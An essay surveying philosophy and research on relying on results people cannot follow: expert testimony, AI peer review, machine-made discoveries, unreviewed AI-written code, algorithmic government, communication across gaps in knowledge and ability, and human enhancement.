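Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig's example is a 99-author physics paper about short-lived "charmed" particles. About fifty physicists collected the data, and the team then went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events. No one could have done the experiment alone, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. According to Hardwig, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, perhaps without even fully understanding it, or the group knows it and no single member does.

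His one important condition is that a chain of people who take one another's word "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". If everyone at a dinner believes a rumour only because someone else at the table does, the rumour has no support.

Machine-made results can often meet this condition, because it requires evidence but not an explanation. A researcher who runs a drug trial may have excellent evidence that a drug works and no idea why. The people who compiled the Riemann proof had excellent evidence that it was valid before anyone understood it. But if a number in the physics paper looked odd, the team could ask whoever had worked on it for the reasoning, whereas people who find an odd number in a machine's result may have to ask the machine and then decide whether to believe its answer.

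### What could replace the expert?

Hardwig says that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) rejects this claim but keeps the rest of Hardwig's view. The disagreement matters more for machines, because a good track record may be the only reason people have to trust them. Almassi's view seems more plausible here. If a forecaster's predictions of rain have come true 95 times out of 100, her next one is a good reason to take an umbrella, even if nobody understands her method.

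*Experts* (Goldman 2001) discusses how a novice can use track records. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculations but can see whether an eclipse happens on the day the astronomer predicted. A record of correct predictions can be strong evidence. If a machine has answered 300 questions that we can check, all correctly, we can be about 95% confident that it gets fewer than 1% of similar questions wrong.

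People can build up a record of a machine's accuracy only on questions whose answers they can eventually check, but they most need the machine for the other questions, which may not be similar enough for the record to apply. A good record on tomorrow's weather is little evidence that the machine can predict the climate in 2150, and a good record on short proofs may be little evidence that its long proofs are correct.

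Independent checks can help when waiting will not show whether a result is correct. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of the serious errors in scientific papers. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only 1 error in 1,000. If they all miss the same errors, they will miss 100 in 1,000, and the second and third reviewers will catch nothing that the first missed.

AI reviewers may be closer to the second case than human ones are. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) assessed reviews of papers in Nature-family journals with the help of 45 scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. This doesn't prove that AI reviewers miss the same errors, since two good reviewers will both notice an obvious flaw. The AI reviews were also useful, as 81.8% of the points that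 only AI reviewers raised were correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers probably provides less independent checking than its size suggests.

In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) expects AI to eventually both write and review scientific papers, because it produces text faster than people can read it. If the writer and the reviewers were copies of one model, their agreement would be very little evidence that a paper was correct.

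People can test a result without understanding it. If they drive lorries across a bridge to see whether it holds, the outcome doesn't depend on whether any human or machine understands the design. But a test covers only the conditions in which someone ran it, and a person who doesn't understand a result has trouble predicting what will happen when those conditions change.

### Stranded discoveries

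In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter (2026) worries that people will never test many of the discoveries machines make. AI systems might express their findings in concepts that don't match ours, or write for other AI systems instead of for people. A discovery could then be "stranded" in a mass of output that no laboratory, hospital or regulator can interpret or act on. Carter uses "legibility" to cover both whether a trained person can read a result and whether institutions can work with it.

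Carter's evidence that machines will drift away from human language is thin. He mentions Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026. Users registered more than 2.5 million agents, and some stopped using English, but Carter admits that what they produced was closer to "AI slop" than to science. He also cites chess programs, but these show that people can benefit from results they can't follow, since a player can use a program's move without understanding it.

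Carter nonetheless claims that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". Yet his own example is metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over about seventy years, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Doctors could use it because they knew what it was for, how much to give and how to measure a patient's blood sugar afterwards.

Carter anticipates this objection and replies that metformin came out of long human work in herbal medicine, chemical purification, animal studies and clinical trials. That history gave people reasons to try the drug. But a trial compares patients who take a drug with patients who don't, and it works the same way whether a herbalist, a chemist or a machine suggested the drug.

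The history of metformin also shows why partial understanding is useful. The kidneys clear the drug from the body, so it can build up dangerously in someone whose kidneys are failing. Doctors who know this can test a patient's kidneys first, even though they can't fully explain how the drug lowers blood sugar. A close chemical relative, phenformin, also lowered blood sugar, but it sometimes caused a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. These deaths were rare and took much longer to notice than the drug's benefit. Doctors prescribed phenformin for about twenty years before American regulators withdrew it in the late 1970s because of this risk.

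Carter's claim is therefore too strong if "interpreted" means "explained". It is much more plausible if "interpreted" means that people know how to act on a result and how to tell if it fails. Suppose a machine reports that patients in "immune state 4,112" recover faster on a certain drug. If the machine also supplies a blood test for that state, a hospital can run a trial without anyone knowing what the state is. If it supplies only a theory in terms that nobody can connect to a measurement, the hospital cannot act on the result.

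Even usable discoveries could wait a long time to be tested, because each drug trial takes years and needs hundreds of volunteers. Better explanations could help people choose which drugs to test first, but they wouldn't make the trials much faster.

Carter doesn't want to slow research down. He proposes new institutions and tools for making it legible:

- Archives would store machine-made findings in a form that people can search and question. Preprint servers and UniProt, a database of proteins, are partial models, but nobody designed them for the speed of AI research.
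- Explanatory systems would specialise in making findings clear to human researchers, who could then decide which to study further.
- A "translation layer" would connect human science with AI science as their concepts moved apart. Carter also wants researchers to study how communities of AI scientists change, so that people can see where the two diverge.

An archive would be the easiest to build, but storing a finding doesn't ensure that anyone will understand it. The explanatory systems would do more, but they would need protection against explanations that are persuasive but wrong. Researchers are trying to provide that protection through debate between AI systems. The translation layer raises another problem, because a message may pass through several translations before it reaches someone who can use it.

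### Ten retellings

Suppose a machine makes a discovery and explains it to a slightly weaker machine, which explains it to a weaker one, and so on through specialists, teachers and journalists to the public. Suppose there are ten retellings, and each keeps 90% of what matters in the version before it. The share that survives is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so the public receives about 35% of what mattered, although nobody in the chain did a bad job.

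Checking can reduce the loss, but how much depends heavily on which earlier version the checker uses. Suppose that after each retelling she restores half of whatever she finds missing. If she compares the retelling only with the version just before it, she can't notice anything that disappeared earlier, so each stage keeps 95% instead of 90% and the loss still builds up. If she compares it with the original discovery, she can also restore things that disappeared several stages ago.

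| Retellings | No checking | Checking against the previous version | Checking against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 93% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 91% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 91% |

With checks against the original, the share settles at about 91% no matter how long the chain gets. The checker restores more as more goes missing, until the repairs balance the losses.

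The checker must be able to read the original. If only the most capable machines can, they have to do the checking, and people must decide whether to trust them. It might be more practical for each interpreter to check against a version two or three stages back, which she may be able to follow with effort.

The example counts only what a retelling leaves out, and some omissions do no harm. A good teacher leaves out what her students don't need, and a patient may need only the dose and the side effects. But people also add mistakes, as several outlets did when they repeated Alpöge's joke about a 250,000-page proof as fact. An added mistake can be more harmful than an omission because it looks like part of the message.

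### Software that people use without reading

For a program, the original is the code, and companies have long asked engineers to read one another's code before using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this practice at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before someone merges them into the main version.

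He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In early 2025, before the order, active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 they averaged 44.3, 2.09 times as many, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The code changes had also become larger. Because the order coincided with other changes at the company and developers chose when to start using AI, He and colleagues estimate more cautiously that AI itself raised each developer's output by a factor of about 1.46.

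The company's reviewers couldn't keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because there were about 310 pull requests in the later period for every 100 in the earlier one. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

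Even so, the code didn't obviously get worse. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

None of this shows whether anyone understood the code. People revert a change after noticing that it causes trouble, so a low revert rate may mean that the code is good or that nobody has found the problem yet. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, service failures and how hard the code will be to maintain. The merge rate is even less informative, because the company had made approval easier by automating more of it. The review figures are also imperfect, because an engineer can approve a change in silence after reading it carefully, or comment on a variable's name without understanding the rest.

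A better test would ask engineers to explain a piece of code, predict what would break if they changed it, and then change it without AI. He and colleagues also cite a study which found that AI tools weaken developers' understanding of their code, and a controlled experiment which found that code written with AI's help was no harder for other developers to change later.

Review also teaches engineers how the program works. An engineer who has read a colleague's change may be the person the company needs when that part of the program fails two years later. If fewer people read the changes, the company could lose this knowledge while its metrics stay the same.

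Code is one of the easier things to use without anyone having read it. Automatic tests can run thousands of times a day, and users complain when something breaks. An engineer can also often undo a change in minutes, which a city can't do with a bridge.

### Must citizens be able to follow a decision?

Unlike a patient offered a drug, a citizen can't refuse a tax bill on the grounds that she doesn't understand it. John Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues that government by algorithm may therefore be illegitimate even when it works well. By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms organise public decisions and limit how far people can take part in them. He expects officials to adopt algorithms for good reasons, such as speed and accuracy, and to end up with a system that nobody can follow.

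His small-scale example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each item to any shelf with space. The workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher fears that something similar could happen to public decisions, and he argues as follows:

1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and comprehend it.
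2. Relying more on algorithms leaves people less scope to do either.
3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Someone who thinks only outcomes matter will reject the first premise. Danaher answers that such a person might have to approve of treating witnesses cruelly if it led to more accurate verdicts. This is a good reason to care about procedures, but it doesn't show that people must be able to understand them, because cruel treatment harms a witness whether or not she understands it.

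Danaher considers whether a general idea of how a system works is enough. Citizens might know that a tax authority's algorithm picks out the people most likely to be evading tax, without knowing which factors it uses to pick them. Danaher thinks that giving citizens only this general idea fails to treat them as moral equals. They don't need every technical detail, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors behind the decision.

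Even so, he doesn't want governments to give up algorithms. They could help an understaffed tax office catch evaders. Well-designed ones might also be less prejudiced than officials, though algorithms can copy officials' prejudices. He sees a trade-off in which people get better results and perhaps fairer treatment but lose some of their ability to understand decisions and take part in them.

One reply is that citizens need to contest decisions more than they need to understand the system that makes them. Danaher discusses proposals to tell people when an algorithm has singled them out, show them the evidence against them and let them appeal to a court. Suppose a city allocates housing using an algorithm with 300 factors, and the algorithm turns down a woman because someone recorded her income as £62,000 instead of £26,000. She can prove the mistake and get a new decision without understanding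 the other 299 factors.

It is harder for an applicant to contest the rule itself. If the algorithm penalises people who have moved house often, she may never find out. But an auditor could submit thousands of invented applications that differ only in the number of moves and see whether the decisions change. People can therefore find some unfair rules in a system they can't read, if they have access to it and think to test for them.

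Danaher doubts that human review will be enough. Reviewers may be unable to understand a system that cannot be explained in human terms. If it can be explained, most citizens and judges will need experts to do so, and rule by algorithm will turn into rule by experts. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* argues that people are left dependent in troubling ways whether officials tell them which changes to their applications would have altered the decision or publish how the system works. Pamuk wants explanations that help the public scrutinise those in power.

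Hardwig's argument makes dependence on experts look less alarming, since nobody can avoid it. Danaher accepts that governments already depend on experts but thinks we should reduce that dependence if we can. He considers giving every citizen an AI assistant to interpret the government's algorithms. When he wrote, teams of people and computers played the best chess, but very strong players could handicap their teams by overruling the computer too often. A citizen with an assistant might likewise do best by agreeing with whatever it told her. Carter thinks human partners have added nothing in chess since AlphaZero.

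Other philosophers question whether legitimacy requires comprehension. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of the government's duties to them. On this view, secrecy about a housing algorithm would be wrong if it stopped the woman from exercising a right to appeal. *Legitimacy and automated decisions* (Chomanski, 2022) examines Danaher's argument in light of how much voters and policymakers can be expected to know, and finds good reasons for governments to use algorithms anyway. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but most people don't think this makes the bank illegitimate.

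Even when an algorithm produces good results and people can appeal its decisions, replacing officials with it may remove a check on government. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who can disagree and resist from within. A clerk may refuse an order to evict families illegally, but an algorithm will do whatever its operators have set it to do unless someone has built in a safeguard. This concern would remain even if every citizen understood the algorithm perfectly.

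People don't always mind when a machine decides. *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy* found that it didn't matter to the people surveyed whether a person or an algorithm allocated COVID-19 vaccines. This finding can't settle whether such decisions are legitimate, because people can accept an illegitimate decision or resent a legitimate one.

Vaccine allocation also shows the limits of good results as a defence, because people disagree about which results are good. A system might predict that one plan would save the most lives and that another, which gives more doses to the young, would save the most years of life. Citizens may have to take these predictions on trust, as Hardwig does relativity. They can argue about which plan is fairer without following the calculations, but someone has to tell them that there are two plans and how many lives and years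 of life would be lost under each.

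## How well do people communicate across large gaps in knowledge and ability?

Doctors, teachers and engineers explain specialist knowledge to people without it every day, with mixed success. Their experience is the closest evidence we have about much wider gaps, since nobody yet has the kind of enhancement that would create one. A listener can acquire knowledge she lacks, but a gap in ability may limit how much she can take in. The two kinds of gap are hard to study separately because more able people usually also know more.

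### What speakers take for granted

The psychologist Herbert Clark used the term "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation think they share. Two cardiologists who have just met can talk about a patient's ejection fraction because each assumes that the other learned the term in training. When talking to the patient, they would have to describe it as the share of the heart's blood that is pumped out with each beat. Speakers also rely on what they can both see and what they have already said to each other.

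People can build common ground quickly. In a 1986 study by Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, one person described twelve abstract figures to a partner behind a screen, who had to put copies of them in the same order. Speakers used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about eight by the sixth. One speaker first described a figure as somebody ice-skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater".

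The partners managed this by interrupting, asking questions and suggesting names of their own. In 1989, Michael Schober and Clark had other people listen in on such conversations. These eavesdroppers heard every word but placed fewer figures correctly than the partners did. They couldn't ask which arm the speaker meant. A listener who can ask questions therefore has an advantage over someone who only reads a transcript.

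Speakers also adjust to what a listener knows. Isaacs and Clark (1987) asked pairs of people to arrange postcards of New York, and in some pairs only one person knew the city. Within a few exchanges, the partners worked out who knew it. The New Yorkers then added descriptions to the names of buildings, and their partners began to learn the names. Shatz and Gelman (1973) found that even four-year-olds adjust, using shorter and simpler sentences with two-year-olds than with adults.

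However, the New Yorker can tell at once that her partner doesn't know a building's name, and she can easily supply it. People do much worse when they can't tell what the listener doesn't know.

### The curse of knowledge

People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it. Economists named this the "curse of knowledge" in 1989, and the best-known illustration comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral dissertation at Stanford. Newton gave some students a list of 25 well-known songs, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and asked them to tap out the rhythm of one on a table while a partner tried to name it. According to Gizmodo, about fifty students took part, and the tappers expected their partners to recognise about half the songs. The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners* reports that the listeners recognised 2.5% of the 120 songs tapped, or three songs.

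The tappers could hear the tune in their heads as they tapped, but the listeners heard only knocks. However, tapping is an unusually poor way to communicate, because it leaves out the melody and the words, and the listeners couldn't ask for a hint. We can therefore infer little about ordinary conversation from the size of the error.

Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues (2005) looked for the same mistake in ordinary language. They asked people to send a partner sarcastic and serious statements, and to predict how often the partner would correctly tell them apart. A partner who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

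| How people sent the statements | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| By voice | 78% | 73% |
| By email | 78% | 56% |

The senders were nearly right about speech, but they expected email to work just as well, presumably because they could still hear their own tone of voice in their heads as they typed. Like the participants in Newton's study, they overestimated how well they would be understood, but by far less.

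Greater expertise can make it harder to predict how beginners will perform. In 1999, Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long beginners would take to learn some tasks on a mobile phone, a device then unfamiliar to many people. Experts underestimated the time more than people with moderate experience did, and prompting them to remember their own early difficulties didn't help much. If this pattern extends to enhancement, a highly enhanced person might be worse than a slightly enhanced one at guessing what will confuse everyone else.

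### When the middle of an explanation is missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, described a related mistake in his 2007 essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. The inferential distance between two people is roughly the number of reasoning steps between what the listener already accepts and what the speaker wants to explain. Speakers tend to assume it is one or two steps when it may be ten.

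For example, a woman tests positive for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test detects every case, but it also gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. Her doctor tells her not to worry yet, because the disease is rare and the result is probably wrong. The woman has read that the test is 99% accurate, so she thinks the doctor is just trying to comfort her. He has left out these steps:

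1. Of every 1,000 people who take the test, about one has the disease and tests positive.
2. The other 999 are healthy, but 1% of them, or about ten, test positive too.
3. About eleven people therefore test positive, and only one of them is ill.
4. The woman is one of the eleven, so her chance of being ill is about 9%.

None of these steps is hard. The doctor skipped them because he has taken them so often that "the disease is rare" now seems to him like a complete explanation.

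Psychologists have tested a remedy for this failure: giving people the numbers as counts of patients instead of percentages. Counts supply most of the missing steps. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled 35 papers on such problems in 2017 and found that about 4% of people got the answer right from percentages and about 24% did from counts. Even with counts, then, about three-quarters got it wrong. Most of the people tested were working alone from a written problem, without a doctor to question.

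Yudkowsky traces the habit to evolution. He argues that our ancestors lived in small bands whose members knew much the same things, so an explanation seldom needed more than one step. This is speculative, but his advice doesn't depend on it. He recommends that a speaker start from something the listener already accepts and supply every step from there.

Inferential distance by itself only makes an explanation longer. A physics degree covers hundreds of steps in three or four years, and many students finish it. But the idea of inferential distance assumes that the listener can follow each step once someone points it out, which might not be true when the gap in ability is large.

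### Where the 30-point rule came from

A popular claim on the internet is that two people cannot have a meaningful conversation if their IQs differ by more than about 30 points. Neuroskeptic's *The Myth of The 30 IQ Point "Communication Range"* traces it to a 1987 article by Grady Towers in the journal of the Prometheus Society, a club for people who score above the 99.997th percentile. Towers, who was not a psychologist, credited the idea to the psychologist Leta Hollingworth.

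Hollingworth had made a narrower claim about leadership among children. She wrote that a child leader has to be more intelligent than the group, but not too much more, and that leadership generally won't form or last across a gap of more than about 30 IQ points. She offered this as an observation, without data for the figure. Neuroskeptic points out that Towers made a large leap from this claim to the idea that people that far apart cannot communicate at all.

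Hollingworth searched New York for 23 years and found only twelve children with IQs of 180 or more. Her book *Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet* (1942), published after her death, describes a seven-year-old with an IQ of 178 who took his favourite books from his grandfather's library to school. The other children made fun of him, threw the books on the floor and pulled his hair. He came home in tears and told his grandmother, "They just won't read!"

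Hollingworth reported that most children with IQs above 160 played little with other children unless they were in a special class. She didn't think they were unfriendly. They tried to join in, but the others didn't share their interests, vocabulary or wish to organise the game. According to the Davidson Institute's *Extreme Precocity*, she thought children with IQs this high had little chance of becoming popular leaders in an ordinary school.

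A child can understand a classmate and still not want him as a leader. Many of the children Hollingworth studied were also the youngest and smallest in their class, because their schools had moved them up a year or more. She thought their size, voices and childish clothes made older pupils less likely to elect them.

IQ scores also meant something different then. The test Hollingworth used divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100, so the seven-year-old with an IQ of 178 was performing like an average child of about twelve and a half. It isn't surprising that he and his classmates liked different books. The same IQ gap also meant a larger difference in mental age for older children, with 30 points coming to about two years at seven but more than four at fourteen.

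The rule gives implausible results when applied to modern IQ tests, which compare adults with other adults. Under the rule, a doctor with an IQ of 135 could not have a meaningful conversation with anyone below 105, or about 63% of the population. Patients often misunderstand their doctors, but not on that scale.

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in Britain and the United States and found no level above which more ability harmed work, education, health or social life. If very able people struggled to communicate with most others, we might expect to see some harm. But these outcomes don't measure how well anyone was understood, and very able people may spend most of their time with one another.

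### Simonton's model of influence

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Simonton built a mathematical model of the idea that a leader can be too clever. He first assumed that people are influenced by those cleverer than themselves, because cleverer people solve more problems. On that assumption alone, more intelligence always means more influence, although the gains shrink as fewer people remain to be overtaken.

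Simonton then added two complications. People can't follow someone who is too far above them, and he set the limit at one standard deviation, which was 16 IQ points on the scale he used. People who are cleverer than the speaker can also criticise her and win over her followers. A speaker's influence therefore depends on the share of people who are below her but close enough to follow, minus the share who are above her. For a group with an average IQ of 100, this gives:

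| Speaker's IQ | People below her who can follow | People above her | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | +7 |
| 116 | 34% | 16% | +18 |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | +19 |
| 124 | 24% | 7% | +17 |
| 140 | 6% | 1% | +5 |

In a group with an average IQ of 100, influence peaks at an IQ of 119, about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. The peak rises by the same amount as the group's average, so the best IQ for leading a group that averages 110 is about 129. Someone with an IQ of 140 can still lead a group if its average is high enough.

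The limit of 16 points is an assumption, and the position of the peak can't confirm it. If d is the limit in standard deviations, the peak is at

z = d/2 + (ln 2)/d

standard deviations above the average. With d = 1 this gives 1.19, or an IQ of 119. With d = 2 it gives 1.35, or an IQ of about 122. Doubling the distance across which people can understand one another therefore moves the ideal leader's IQ by less than three points. Evidence that leaders do best at around 120 would fit either limit.

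Simonton also assumed that clever speakers don't simplify what they say, because simplifying might sound condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. If they could simplify without either effect, the limit on comprehension would disappear and more intelligence would always help. Clark's experiments suggest that people adjust to their listeners all the time, though mostly when talking to one person. Finding words that suit everyone in a large, varied group is harder.

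### What happened when researchers tested the model

More than thirty years later, Antonakis, House and Simonton reported the first direct test in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017). They collected ratings of 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies, and had intelligence scores for 171 from a twelve-minute test called the Wonderlic. On average, between seven and eight subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated each manager anonymously. The ratings covered "transformational" leadership, such as inspiring people and giving them individual attention, and "instrumental" leadership, such as setting strategy and helping people do their jobs.

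Antonakis and colleagues then fitted a curve to the ratings, allowing for personality, age, sex, company, country and year. The part that concerns intelligence was

b₁ × IQ + b₂ × IQ²

If b₂ is negative, the curve rises and then falls, peaking at −b₁/(2b₂). Eight of the ten styles that people associate with good leaders showed a clear bend of this kind, with the peak at an IQ of about 120. The model had predicted 124, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had also expected very clever managers to score higher on styles that people associate with bad leaders, such as avoiding decisions, but the data didn't show this.

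The evidence is stronger for the rising part of the curve than for the falling part. The managers' average IQ was about 111, and their scores roughly followed a bell curve, so only about 38 of the 171 would have scored above 120 and about ten above 128. A curve of this shape also must fall after its peak, so it can show a decline even where the real ratings only level off.

A bigger problem for studying communication is that the researchers never tested the subordinates who did the rating. They assumed an average IQ of about 106, based on typical scores for office workers, so they didn't measure the gap between any manager and her staff. They also didn't test whether staff understood their manager. Staff may give a manager low marks because they can't follow her, because she seems aloof, or because they understood her plan and disliked it.

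A leader's ratings can also differ from her results. Scientific American notes that groups with smarter leaders do better on objective measures. Antonakis and colleagues make the same point about American presidents. Presidents' estimated intelligence is strongly related to how highly historians rate their performance, but the brightest have tended to win office by the narrowest margins. They quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand".

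### How people close the gap

There is fairly good evidence on how people with more knowledge can best pass it on to people with less. In 2020, Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan pooled 96 randomised trials of tutoring and found that it raised pupils' scores by 0.37 standard deviations on average, which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 64% of it. A tutor can find out what a particular pupil has missed, which a lecturer with two hundred students can't.

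Experts can also explain things better if somebody tells them what the listener knows. Matthias Nückles, Jörg Wittwer and Alexander Renkl (2005) studied computer experts who answered laypeople's questions online. Some of the experts saw an assessment of how much the questioner already knew. The laypeople they answered learned more and had to ask fewer follow-up questions. Like the New Yorkers with the postcards, the experts were willing to adjust their explanations, but online they needed help to see that they should.

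The simplest way to find out whether someone has understood is to ask them to explain it back. Dean Schillinger and colleagues (2003) recorded doctors talking to diabetes patients who had trouble reading medical information. The doctors introduced 124 new ideas and checked the patient's recall or understanding of only 15. Patients whose doctors did check were more likely to have their blood sugar under control, although good doctors may both check more often and treat diabetes better. Much of the difficulty that seems to come from a gap in knowledge may therefore come from not checking.

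Beginners sometimes teach novices better than experts do. In 2001 Hinds, Michael Patterson and Jeffrey Pfeffer had experts and beginners teach novices to wire an electronic circuit. The novices taught by beginners did better on that circuit, because the beginners gave concrete instructions. Those taught by experts did better on a different circuit, because the experts had explained more of the general principles. A chain of teachers, each knowing only a little more than the next, might therefore pass on instructions better than the principles behind them.

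### Why these findings may not extend to wider gaps

In nearly all these studies, the listener could have learned what the speaker knew. For example, the layperson could have become a computer expert, and the newcomer could have moved to New York. The studies measure how quickly and how well people close a gap they can close, so the results can't show what would happen if one person had ideas that the other couldn't form.

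People also differ from one another less than talk of genius suggests. A Nobel laureate and a poor student see the same colours, get tired, and can keep only a few things in mind at once. They share most of a lifeworld, the background of experience that speakers take for granted, though blind and sighted people already share less of it. Clark's speakers could say "the ice skater" because both partners had bodies and had seen people skate. Enhancement might change some of what every pair in these experiments had in common.

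Even good data on today's gaps in ability would not show how well people would communicate across much larger ones. If listeners understood 95% of an explanation from someone 10 IQ points above them, 90% from someone 20 points above, and 85% from someone 30 points above, a straight-line trend would predict that they still understand half at a gap of 100 points. But the same data would also fit a pattern in which understanding collapses at 50 points, because explanations no longer fit into a listener's memory, or one in which it stops falling, because cleverer speakers are better at explaining.

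The widest gap in ability that most people deal with is between adults and small children. Parents manage it by choosing what to say as well as how to say it. A father can keep a two-year-old away from the stove by telling her it is hot, but he can't explain why the family chose a fixed-rate mortgage, however simple his words are. He can save that explanation until she is older, but an unenhanced adult wouldn't grow into an enhanced speaker's explanation in the same way.

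## What would enhancement do to communication between enhanced and unenhanced people?

There are no highly enhanced people to study, so writers on this question argue from philosophy, fiction and the closest real cases. Laura Cabrera and John Weckert's *Human Enhancement and Communication* (2013), one of the few sustained treatments, asks whether some enhancements could change people's shared lifeworld so radically that human communication "as we know it" would end.

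### The argument from shared lifeworlds

John Danaher, whose argument about government by algorithm came up earlier, restated their case in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Will human enhancement cause problems for interpersonal communication?* (2016). Cabrera accepted his version when he interviewed her. It goes roughly like this:

1. People need a shared lifeworld to communicate.
2. They share one partly because they have similar bodies, senses, mental capacities and social lives.
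3. Some radical enhancements could change people's bodies, senses and mental capacities dramatically.
4. Those enhancements could therefore change how much of a lifeworld people share.
5. They could therefore cause communication problems.

Danaher illustrates the first premise with an Irish warning that it is "fierce wet" outside. A foreigner may not know the idiom, but she knows what rain is and why people prefer to stay dry, so he can explain it in a sentence. If she had never had a body that could get wet, he would have to explain much more.

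The premise is plausible if sharing a lifeworld is a matter of degree. Very different lifeworlds seem to make communication harder but not impossible. *The concept of the schizophrenic lifeworld revisited* argues this about people with schizophrenia, whose experience can be very unlike other people's. It argues that understanding them may take long conversations and much imagination, but that their world is not impenetrable.

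The third premise also has critics. According to *Adapting Ourselves, Instead of the Environment*, technology has shaped human life since someone first used a natural object as a tool, so enhancement continues an old practice. Meacham (2015), in *The Subject of Enhancement*, describes philosophers who likewise see no difference in kind between new biomedical enhancements and the technologies people already accept. Writing, for example, changed what people could remember and work out, yet people who can read still talk easily with people who can't. But a long history of harmless changes doesn't guarantee that the next one will be, especially if it is large and only some people get it.

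Cabrera and Weckert conclude only that problems could arise, and according to Danaher, they call their arguments speculative. To show that enhancement would end communication as we know it, they would also need to show that people could not solve these problems by explaining themselves, and their cases give mixed support for that.

### Bodies, senses and memories

The case about bodies comes from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Alice, who has changed size several times in a day, tells the Caterpillar that this is very confusing, and he replies that it isn't. Cabrera and Weckert suggest that the two are failing to communicate because a caterpillar stretches and shrinks whenever it moves. But the Caterpillar seems to understand what Alice says, and disagrees with it. Alice later suggests that his feelings may be different from hers, which explains their disagreement well.

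Danaher links the case to "morphological freedom", the freedom to change one's body, which some advocates of enhancement defend. People might add wings or tails, or try to live as software without a body. A winged person could still tell a wingless friend that turning in a strong wind hurts her shoulders, but someone without a body would have less shared experience to draw on when describing their own.

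Cabrera and Weckert's argument has merit when it comes to the senses. The philosophers Bryan Magee, who could see, and Martin Milligan, who was blind, published an exchange of letters about blindness. Magee insisted that Milligan could never know what seeing red is like, but each man could follow the other. Experiments also support the idea that blind and sighted people can understand each other. In 2019 Marina Bedny and colleagues found that people blind from birth judged the similarity of verbs such as "peek", "glance" and "stare" almost exactly as sighted people did. They had learned the meanings from conversation.

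Cabrera and Weckert contrast the letters with H. G. Wells's story *The Country of the Blind* (1904). A sighted mountaineer called Nunez falls into an isolated valley whose people have been blind for generations and have no word for seeing. He expects to become king, but the villagers think he is mad, and their doctor proposes to cure him by removing his eyes.

Danaher hypothesizes that people who lack a sense most others have will communicate well enough, but people who have a sense most others lack will have serious problems. Milligan grew up among sighted people and had to learn their language, whereas the villagers had no reason to learn Nunez's.

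Only one of these two cases happened. Even in the story, Nunez and the villagers understand each other about work, food and marriage, and he falls in love with one of them. Communication fails only when he talks about sight, mainly because the villagers don't believe him. He could have convinced them by reliably telling them things they could later check by touch. He tries this once, predicting that a man will arrive by a certain path, but the man turns off it.

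Danaher doubts that enhanced senses would cause much trouble. He thinks the changes are unlikely to be so radical and sudden, and points out that Nunez came from a different society and had little time to adjust. Someone who could see infrared would have grown up with everyone else and would already speak their language. Danaher makes an exception for a future in which people with enhanced senses live apart from the rest of society. They might do so voluntarily, because people often choose to live and work with others like themselves.

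Enhanced senses could also disturb a conversation without making it unintelligible. Danaher imagines glasses that constantly display predictions of what other people will do. If a wife's glasses show a 70% chance that her husband is about to apologise, both will understand the apology, but it may mean less to her.

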